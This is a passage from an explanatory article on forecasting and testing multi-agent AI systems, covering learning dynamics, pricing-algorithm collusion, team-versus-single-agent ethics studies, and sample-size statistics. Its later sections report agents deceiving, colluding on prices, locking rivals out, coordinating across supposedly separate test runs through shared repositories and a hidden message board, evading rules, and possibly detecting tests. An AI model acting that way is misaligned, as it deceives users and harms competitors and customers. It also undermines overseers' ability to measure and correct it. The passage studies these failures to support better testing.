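Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of move *i*, *u*<sub>i</sub> is the average payoff of that move against the opponent's current probabilities, and *ū* is the player's average payoff over all three moves. Moves that do better than average become more frequent. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model the shares of competing species. It also approximates reinforcement learning when the learning steps are very small.

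The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, but learning does not lead them there. If ties are worth nothing, the players' probabilities of choosing each move keep changing in a regular pattern. If ε is 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points lead to chaos, meaning that two almost identical starts soon produce completely different play. For ε = 0.5, Sato and colleagues list five starting points that differ only in how often the first player chooses paper rather than scissors. Play was chaotic when that player initially chose paper 1, 2, 3 or 4 per cent of the time, and regular at 5 per cent. There is also a regular starting point arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so measuring the starting point more precisely may not be enough to predict which kind of play will follow.

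Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose a forecaster's error in a player's probabilities starts at one in a million and doubles every ten rounds. After 100 rounds, the error is about 0.001, which hardly matters. After 200 rounds, it is about 1, the largest possible error in a probability, so the forecast is worthless. Knowing the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 100 rounds. In the most chaotic case that Sato and colleagues computed, errors doubled about every 11 units of time.

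For software, this matters only if the forecaster has inexact information. Two programs whose stored numbers are all known form a deterministic system, and a copy that does the same arithmetic will repeat their play exactly. But nobody can make such a copy if one of the programs belongs to another company, or if either takes in data from outside.

### Larger games

To find out how common this behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. They used a learning rule that economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score *Q*<sub>i</sub> for every move and updates it at each step:

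*Q*<sub>i</sub> (new) = (1 − α) *Q*<sub>i</sub> (old) + average payoff of move *i*

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e<sup>β*Q*<sub>i</sub></sup>. The number α measures how quickly the player forgets, and β measures how strongly it prefers moves with high scores.

Learning usually settled down if the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss, but usually didn't if they had long memories and unrelated payoffs. Sato's players correspond to α = 0, so they never forget, which may be why they could behave chaotically even in a zero-sum game.

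In the most chaotic games, a move could have a probability as low as 10<sup>−72</sup> for a long time and then suddenly become likely. Payoffs went through quiet periods interrupted by bursts of large changes, which a short test could easily miss. The chaos often involved so many independent quantities that play was practically random. The 2017 paper *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* found chaos even in games with only two moves per player, but that chaos involved few independent quantities. Galla and Farmer point out that an observer can learn to forecast this simpler chaos from past play, whereas forecasting the more complex kind would require an unrealistic amount of data.

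Their results do make it possible to estimate, without simulation, whether learning will settle, given how long the players' memories are and how their payoffs are related. But the estimate is for random games, so it may not hold for a market or a road network.

### Undecidable learning and unreachable equilibria

Learning can be even harder to predict than chaos implies. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved that players who follow the replicator equation can imitate almost any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired, given the right two-player game. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), they proved that such players can simulate a universal computer. It follows, as it does for the Game of Life, that for some games no algorithm can always tell whether learning will ever reach a given set of situations,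 such as those close to an equilibrium.

The proof assumes continuous time, probabilities with unlimited precision and a specially built game. Andrade and colleagues' upper limit on the number of moves in this game works out to about 10<sup>17</sup>, although they expect that far fewer would be enough. For multiplicative weights, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation that software can run, they proved only that it can simulate computations of limited length. They stress that the problem may well be decidable for a particular game or learning rule.

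*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning rule in a broad class leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. Checking only the equilibria is therefore not always enough to anticipate what agents using such a rule will do. The class contains every continuous rule that determines the players' next probabilities from their current ones, even if the rule uses all the payoffs. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all possible pairs of strategies has none, a continuous rule cannot bring every starting point to the loop.

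In some games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no such rule always leads even to an approximate equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategies. Slightly changing the payoffs of one of these games gives another game with the same property, so they are not isolated exceptions.

The theorem does not cover rules that use chance or remember earlier play, and Milionis and colleagues mention a random rule that almost certainly reaches approximate equilibria. The impossibility of reaching exact equilibria also depends on unusual coincidences in the payoffs. For games without these coincidences, they describe a rule that reaches exact equilibria, but every known way of constructing it takes exponential time.

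Even if agents reached an equilibrium, that alone would not make the system safe. In the undersea cable example, one of the two equilibria was for both AI systems to act without waiting for their humans.

### What vanishing regret guarantees

Averages are much easier to predict than individual rounds. An agent's regret compares what it actually paid with what it would have paid by using the best single action in every round, while the others did what they did:

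*R*(*T*) = (1/*T*) [Σ<sub>t</sub> *c*(*t*) − min<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> *c*(*a*, *t*)]

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *c*(*t*) is the agent's cost in round *t*, and *c*(*a*, *t*) is the cost it would have had in that round if it had chosen action *a*. If a driver's commute averaged 40 minutes, and always taking the bridge would have averaged 35, the driver's regret is at least 5 minutes. An agent has vanishing regret if *R*(*T*) falls to zero or below as *T* grows.

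Several simple learning rules guarantee vanishing regret whatever the other agents do, so developers can prove it for one agent at a time. One such rule is multiplicative weights, provided its learning rate ε shrinks suitably over time. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each action by (1 − ε)<sup>cost</sup> and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

If every agent has vanishing regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent could reduce its average loss by committing to one fixed action in advance. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example with four players and six resources, which could be robots and charging points. Each robot's loss is the number of robots at its point, including itself. Suppose the robots always occupy either points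 0, 2 and 4 or points 1, 3 and 5, with two robots at one of the three points, and all such arrangements are equally frequent. Each robot's average loss is then 1.5. A robot that always went to point 0 would find an average of 0.5 other robots there, so its average loss would also be 1.5. No robot has any regret, although each would have a loss of only 1 if they used four different points.

Roughgarden's "smoothness" argument limits how much a group can lose in this way. It applies, for example, to congestion games, in which agents choose resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of each resource depends on how many agents use it. If the costs are linear, the argument goes as follows:

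1. Suppose that using a road costs as much as the number of cars on it. Today *z* cars use the road, and in the cheapest possible arrangement *y* cars would use it. If one of those *y* drivers switched to the road today and nobody else moved, it would find at most *z* + 1 cars there, including its own. For all *y* drivers, each switching alone, this adds up to at most *y*(*z* + 1).
2. For all whole numbers *y* and *z*, *y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*². The road's total cost is *y*² in the cheapest arrangement and *z*² today.
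3. Adding up all the roads gives a limit on what drivers would pay if each switched alone to its route in the cheapest arrangement. The limit is 5/3 of the lowest possible total, *O*, plus 1/3 of today's total.
4. With vanishing regret, drivers in the long run pay no more than they would have paid by always taking those routes. Their average total *A* therefore satisfies *A* ≤ (5/3)*O* + (1/3)*A*, which means that *A* ≤ (5/2)*O*.

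In the limit, the group's average total cost is thus at most 2.5 times the optimum, and in some games it gets that high. The bound is compositional because it holds for any number of drivers, even if they use different learning rules, as long as each one, checked separately, has vanishing regret.

Before regret has vanished, the argument still gives a limit of 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the sum of the drivers' regrets. If 100 drivers each have a regret of 2 minutes a day, their regrets add 300 minutes to the limit on the daily total, or 3 minutes per driver.

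### A predictable average and an unpredictable path

Regret depends only on sums over all rounds, which are the same whatever order the rounds come in, so a bound on regret cannot restrict that order. For example, in 2021 Andrade and colleagues built a game in which learning reproduces the erratic path of the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos, while the players' regret still vanishes. Sato's players earn exactly the equilibrium payoff on average, even when their play is chaotic.

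For the same reason, a bound on average cost does not establish a safety property such as "no road ever has more than 500 cars on it". That property could fail on one day in a thousand and barely change the average.

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) shows that correct averages can even hide a large loss. In its model, drivers repeatedly choose between two routes, all using multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. Suppose the routes are equally good, and the travel time on each is half the number of drivers on it. According to the paper's formula, with a learning rate of 0.01, traffic settles into an even split if there are fewer than about 800 drivers. With 2,000 drivers, about 99.3 per cent take one route one day and the other the next, because they all react to the same congestion at once. Each route still averages half the drivers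 over time.

Averaged over time, each route carries exactly half the traffic, as it would at equilibrium. But the drivers' average travel time is almost twice what it would be with an even split, because nearly all of them are on the same route at any given time. If one route is better than the other, traffic becomes chaotic once there are enough drivers, but the average flows still match the equilibrium exactly.

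For traffic made up of very many drivers, Roughgarden's argument limits total travel time to 4/3 of the optimum, which these drivers exceed. The theorem does not apply to them because their regret does not vanish. A driver who always took the same route would have spent only about half as long travelling. If the learning rate shrank over time, the theorem would eventually apply, but Chotibut and colleagues point out that a large group can first go through a very long period of chaotic behaviour and high travel times. To rule this out, developers have to compare the learning rate with the number of agents, which they cannot do by examining one agent.

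### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that programs can also learn to keep prices high without communicating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and also found high prices, but they dispute the explanation.

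Two simulated firms sell competing products that cost 1 to make. In each round, each firm simultaneously chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If each charged its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. Their joint profit would be highest if both charged about 1.93, as a monopolist would.

Each program uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices, for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the firms could have charged in the previous round. After every round, it corrects the estimate for the price it has just charged:

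new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The programs often try random prices at first, but they do so less and less until they always charge the price with the highest estimate. After two million rounds, the average price was about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program lowered its price too, and then both prices recovered. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as the members of a cartel might.

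#### Training time and realism

One objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, published in 2026, puts the training time at about a million rounds. At one price change an hour, roughly the rate at German petrol stations, that would take about 114 years. Learning is slow partly because a rival that is still setting prices at random doesn't retaliate, so a program cannot learn to cooperate with it. But in some of the paper's runs, more advanced algorithms learned to keep prices high much faster. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation, and programs built on language models are already trained.

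Other objections concern the artificial market. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews the research and notes that the high prices appeared between identical programs that gradually stopped experimenting, while several other studies found those prices fragile. Programs that don't remember past prices, and so cannot punish competitors, can also end up with high prices. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), this happens only if they update their prices at the same time, which real competitors rarely do.

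#### Testing the punishment explanation

While the programs are learning, the state of the system includes 2 × 225 × 15 = 6,750 estimates. Once learning stops, a pair of programs has only 225 joint states, so we can compute exactly what the pair will do from each one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the tables of estimates and did this for every pair.

When they forced one program to undercut the other, they saw the same pattern as Calvano and colleagues in almost all pairs. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program also cut its price when they forced the first to raise its price, and a cartel would have no reason to punish a price increase. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from all 225 states, so they would have recovered after any disturbance. The recovery in these pairs is therefore not evidence of a deliberate response.

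If the programs were really deterring each other, undercutting would be unprofitable. A single round of undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible strategy against the frozen rival increased profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped trying alternatives, even though some would have been more profitable. They trained their programs somewhat differently from Calvano and colleagues, resetting prices to random values every 10,000 rounds, and reran these tests on only five pairs trained in the original way.

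They also paired programs from different training runs. Prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly price, so the high prices depended on the particular pair. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners, but let the programs keep learning. The extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of what a monopoly would gain, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. A regulator who tested the programs against unfamiliar rivals with learning switched off would have found little wrong, but prices could still have risen again once the programs were in use.

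### Which partners a guarantee covers

Developers often don't know which other agents their own will encounter. The most cautious approach is to require a guarantee against every possible partner. Such a guarantee can be useful in a two-player zero-sum game. If ties are worth nothing, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. But the same strategy also only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

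When agents need to cooperate, guarantees of this kind are usually much weaker. Suppose two cars have to make way for an ambulance and succeed only if both pull over to the same side. A car that always pulls to the right fails with a partner that always pulls to the left. By choosing a side at random, a car can guarantee a success rate of 50 per cent with any partner, and no strategy can guarantee more. If it only has to deal with cars that pull to the right, it can guarantee 100 per cent by doing the same.

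Vanishing regret is also a guarantee against every partner, but it takes effect only after many rounds. A car that met the same partner every day would soon learn which side to choose, but a car with an ambulance behind it and an unfamiliar car beside it has only one attempt.

It is therefore often better to give a guarantee for a stated class of partners. A contract defines the class by what partners must do, such as never braking harder than 8 m/s². Roughgarden's bound covers all agents with vanishing regret, including agents that nobody has built yet. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso sampled partners from a narrower class, programs trained separately in the same way, so their result is a statistical estimate.

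A broader class includes more of the partners an agent may meet, but it usually allows a weaker guarantee. People also have to be able to recognise the class. For example, "cars that pull to the right" is a useful description if traffic law requires cars to do so, but "cars that cooperate well with ours" only restates the result the developers want.

#### Two driving conventions

An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a partner falls outside the expected class. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull to the right for emergency vehicles. They trained another copy on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to pull to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model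 described the scene, and each copy chose an action, such as moving to the right lane.

The two specialised models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without the special training. Each specialised model could have passed a test of its own country's rules, and knowing both rules is enough to predict the conflict.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was simple and may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and continuous control. They also did not report results for two models trained on the same country's rules, so some of the difference may have arisen because the special training itself made the models worse at coordinating, rather than because the rules conflicted.

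If agents share a goal and can exchange messages in time, one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. None would gain by lying. The ambulance could then work with any car that understands the announcement and acts on it, whichever side the car's own rules prefer.

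## Testing the assembled system

Developers who can neither prove a property nor predict it from measurements can still run the agents together and look for violations. Those who have a prediction also need to run the agents to check it. Testing works with language models of any size, with agents that keep learning, and with other companies' agents that the tester cannot inspect. But each run tests the agents only once, under one set of conditions, so the value of a test depends on which conditions the tester chose and how often they repeated them.

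### What to vary

| Condition | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | One, two, the planned number, several times as many |
| Roles | Specialists with narrow tasks, generalists who see the whole task |
| Order | Different agents speaking or acting first and last |
| Communication | None, public messages only, private messages |
| Models | Copies of one model, mixtures of several |
| Goals | Shared, partly conflicting, incompatible |

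Even very small groups can behave differently from individual agents. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in discussions between two or three agents. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to someone if more people benefited.

Other effects appear only with more agents. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With two of Anthropic's older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the proportion of proposed changes that reached the shared code fell steeply as the group grew. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents 980, and both left most unfinished. Prompts that prescribed roles or put one agent in charge made little difference.

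Intermediate settings also need testing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 kinds of group failure. They kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and changed one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who could talk to whom or how much it cost to jump a queue. Groups coped well with very clear and very vague assignments but did worst with moderately ambiguous ones, so testing only the extremes would have missed the problem.

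A system's behaviour also depends on whom its agents work for. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests, but these problems varied considerably between models and environments.

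### More combinations than anyone can run

Suppose a system has places for six agents, and ten models are available. Even if the places are interchangeable, so that only the number of copies of each model matters, the number of possible groups is

(10 + 6 − 1)! / (6! × 9!) = 5,005

If the six agents have different roles, there are 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, possible groups. Running each of the 5,005 groups 300 times would take about 1.5 million runs, and that covers only one row of the table above.

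Software testers often settle for covering every pair of settings rather than every combination. If each of the six conditions has five settings, there are 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones include every pair. Testing those 25 would reveal a failure that always occurs when, say, private messages coincide with incompatible goals, but could easily miss one that also requires a particular model.

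A sensible first test uses the configuration that people will use, and later tests change one condition at a time. A population model built from response functions can help testers choose which group sizes or starting points to try in real runs. Testers can also search for failures, for example by trying the most tempting conflicts they can think of. This is a good way to find out whether a failure is possible, but it does not measure how often the failure will happen in use. To estimate that, testers have to sample at random from the situations the system will meet.

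### Teams that work better and behave worse

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of these, a client asked a consultancy for a profitable strategy. The researchers modelled each request on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against wrongdoing. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of roles and simulated the discussion alone.

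One client was a bank that earned most from borrowers who refinanced often or paid late, many of them from low-income households and minority communities. In the example the paper prints, a single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. A team of agents proposed finding them by postcode, selling them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

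Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more requests, and refusals received very high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78 per cent of the original.

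To check the graders, crowdworkers rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the check is better evidence for the difference between the averages than for any individual score.

The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down. Shen and colleagues set targets that no program could fully meet at the same time. Single agents running Opus 4.1 scored about 0.95 out of 1 on ethics, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for teams of two, four or eight.

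In the sepsis task, the ethics score counts only missed cases, so a program that treats every patient gets full marks however much it costs. Most programs written by single agents running a newer model, Opus 4.5, did roughly that by default. Some teams may therefore have scored lower because they tried harder to meet the budget, which a hospital might want. Shen and colleagues define misalignment as deviation from what the aligned single agent does, which is reasonable only where the single agent behaves well.

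A comparison also has to separate the effect of teamwork from other differences. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while independent agents found 21. But the team processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities it found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per unit of text processed.

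#### Where the safeguards got lost

After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that managers split the task into parts, and nobody wrote the ethical constraints into the parts. Agents with a broad role tended to raise concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Altmann and colleagues had described the same kind of loss when developers split a global specification into local ones. The second is that warnings did not spread. Some agents ignored emails from agents that raised concerns, then left them out of later messages.

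In one team's news recommender, one agent wrote documentation that described the aim of limiting misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that placed articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the final list of 50 articles, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. This looks more like a programming error than a decision to put article views before truth, although readers would receive the same articles either way.

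In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) investigated the causes further on the same kinds of tasks. Diffusion of responsibility explained much of the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to explain away problems or treat them as somebody else's job. Neither having agents criticise one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Teams did behave like single agents again when a particular agent was made responsible for the safety of the whole system, or when the coordinator published a document with safety requirements for everyone. Both measures address the proposed causes directly, by assigning responsibility for the lost constraint or by showing it to every agent again.

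#### Whether better models make better teams

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference in ethics between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, so improving the individual model can improve the team. But averages can hide exceptions, and in two of the consultancy scenarios a few Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

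In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and teams by about 0.21 each, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A team of Opus 4.5 agents therefore scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Someone who has to approve a system needs to know whether the team meets the requirement, which can't be determined from the gap. GPT-4.1, for example, had no gap because its teams and single agents both scored badly.

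The fifth model, GPT-5-Mini, often failed to send emails in the right format, and its single agents had much better business results than its teams. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. Shen and colleagues gave their summary of the study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a more cautious title than the paper's, and they acknowledge in it that not all such teams are less ethical. They studied only two applications, and other arrangements might produce teams that behave better than individuals. Jones found no clear trend with capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a more advanced model, had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

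### Who speaks first

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents decide on 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each saw the application and everything earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 orderings of the agents and changed nothing else.

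Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. For small models, it gives a range of 67 to over 95 per cent in one place and a spread of 59 percentage points in another. For large models, the spread is either 14 points or more than 21.

The large models agreed with one another over 99.9 per cent of the time. If the spread was 14 points, for at least one application in seven the same four agents almost always agreed to approve in one order and to decline in another. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that all four had considered the case.

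When the four agents judged independently and another agent combined their answers, the order no longer mattered. But with the smallest model, this system approved about 98 per cent of applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it approved 75 per cent of applicants with low scores and 90 per cent of those with high scores. The size of the model clearly mattered in this comparison too, although the paper argues that safety depends on the structure of the interaction and not on model size.

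Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that structure had little effect. They sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat and some organised around a central agent. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered far more. The two findings are compatible, because the consultants exchanged emails over several rounds and produced a long proposal, whereas each credit agent spoke once before a yes-or-no decision. A developer cannot tell from either study how much order matters in a different system, but a chain of four agents has only 24 possible orders, so the developer can test them all.

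### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in actual use. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, disguised what they were doing and sometimes locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, but 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.

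Whether Mythos 5 passes depends on which property is tested. "The agents eventually settle the conflict by agreement" held in nearly all of its runs. Some of the same runs violated the safety property "no agent ever locks another out", because one agent first won by force and then gave back what it had taken. Even a peaceful ending may not be what the users wanted, since in several runs the agents held a speed contest between the three languages and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. A tester who records only the final state would miss both the lockouts and the way the agents reached agreement.

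Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, which each bought for 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But fierce competition can also lead sellers of identical products to charge the same price, close to cost. Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the matched prices were, which one would need to know to distinguish collusion from competition.

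Training can change such behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Some Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When it trained Opus 4.8 without that training, the behaviour disappeared.

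Changes to the software around the agents can also help, but a change that helps with one task may not help with another. Paliskara and colleagues found that a team leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. For group food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped. Huang and colleagues found that warning agents to be fair or to avoid collusion was often not enough if the environment still rewarded unfairness or collusion.

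### Evidence that stays with one agent

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, would have made the better option clear when combined, so the group could choose well only if its members shared them and took them seriously.

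Anthropic ran 400 such episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. With 400 independent episodes, chance accounts for at most about 5 percentage points in either direction, too little to explain Mythos 5's lead. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, so the groups failed at combining the evidence, which a test of one agent's judgement would not cover. The off-switch game presents the same difficulty, because a group can fail a test that each of its agents passes.

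### How many runs are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, the probability that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at a confidence level of 95 per cent, one sets this equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1 per cent, because at any higher rate fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would be free of failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 clean runs. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times, which was enough to detect large average differences. But if none of 15 runs had contained a serious violation, the true rate could still have been as high as 18 per cent.

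These limits assume that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only 70 per cent of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 runs with no reported failure is about 1.4 per cent.

Measuring a rate precisely takes many more runs than ruling out a high one. Statistical model checking is a method in which a program runs a system or a simulation many times, checks each run against a formal property and estimates how often the property holds. To be at least 95 per cent sure that the estimate is within ε of the true rate, whatever that rate is, it is enough to have

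*n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of one percentage point, ε is 0.01 and *n* is about 18,400. For five points, 738 runs are enough. The formula contains neither the number of agents nor the number of their states, so this method avoids state explosion. It is also cautious. If the rate turns out to be near 2 per cent, a standard approximation gives about 750 runs for an error of one point.

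Often the tester only has to decide whether the failure rate is acceptable. A method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a failure rate of 1 per cent is acceptable and 2 per cent is not, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. The tester can accept the system after about 290 runs without a failure, and each failure raises the number of successful runs needed by about 68. If failures accumulate too quickly, the tester rejects the system early.

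### Copies that fail together

The agents in one large group don't count as separate tests, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started on the game-building task at the same moment, 18 gave their separate working versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several chose the same title for their first story.

Agents that behave alike can overload a system. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity. Many chose the same tactic of automatically repeating their requests many times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model.

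If the correlation between any two agents' outcomes in a run is ρ, then *N* agents carry as much information about the average failure rate as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 50 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 50 / 25.5, or about two. A thousand agents would still be worth only about two. The tester learns much more from 50 separate runs, each with a different situation. And if the property concerns the whole group, such as "the agents never overload the queue", each run is a single observation however many agents take part.

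Correlation also weakens safeguards that rely on several agents checking the same thing. Suppose three agents review each refund, and each misses 10 per cent of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 per cent of bad refunds get past all three. If the agents are copies that all make the same decision half of the time and otherwise decide independently (a correlation of 0.5), about 5 per cent get past all three, 50 times as many. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families.

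#### Runs that are not separate

Separate runs can also be correlated. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found during cybersecurity tests that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. In an evaluation at OpenAI, agents set up a hidden message board in shared software and passed on ways to get around the rules. In both cases, the testers thought they were testing agents one at a time but were actually testing a group.

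Suppose 300 runs are split into ten batches of 30, and a shared resource makes outcomes within each batch correlate at 0.5. By the formula above, each batch is equivalent to about two independent runs, and the whole series to about 19. If no run failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be roughly 15 per cent instead of 1 per cent. To keep runs independent, testers have to give each one its own accounts, files and network, and delete them afterwards.

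### Conditions that nobody tested

These calculations apply only to the conditions from which the tester drew the runs. If the tests cover 95 per cent of the situations that a system will meet, and 300 runs in them finish without a failure, the failure rate in those situations is at most about 1 per cent. But the system might fail in all the others. The overall limit is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 5, or about 6 per cent, and more runs in the tested situations cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

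A new model, a longer prompt or a few more agents can each create a condition that nobody has tested. Earlier results sometimes apply to the new condition, but a tester needs a reason to think so, such as a proof that larger groups add no new behaviour or a response function that stays the same as the group grows. Without such a reason, a test of ten agents that finds no failures sets no statistical limit on how often a system of eleven will fail.

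Agents that can detect a test cause a more serious problem. One of Shen and colleagues' scenarios is based on Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and kept pollution low only while they lasted. Repeating the official test would have given the same misleading result. A language model may likewise detect that its customers are implausible or its company has no history, and behave differently. Even a million clean tests would then put no limit on its failure rate in use. Testers can make the environment more realistic and compare behaviour in more and less obvious tests, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the agents failed to detect the tests.

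### What developers publish

Developers of leading models usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In August 2026, Anderson found that these cards evaluated agents individually, with only two exceptions. The card for Anthropic's Opus 5 included some basic tests of group abilities, and some cards reported results from Vending Bench Arena. Companies may run other tests without publishing them, but then outsiders cannot judge how a model behaves in a group.

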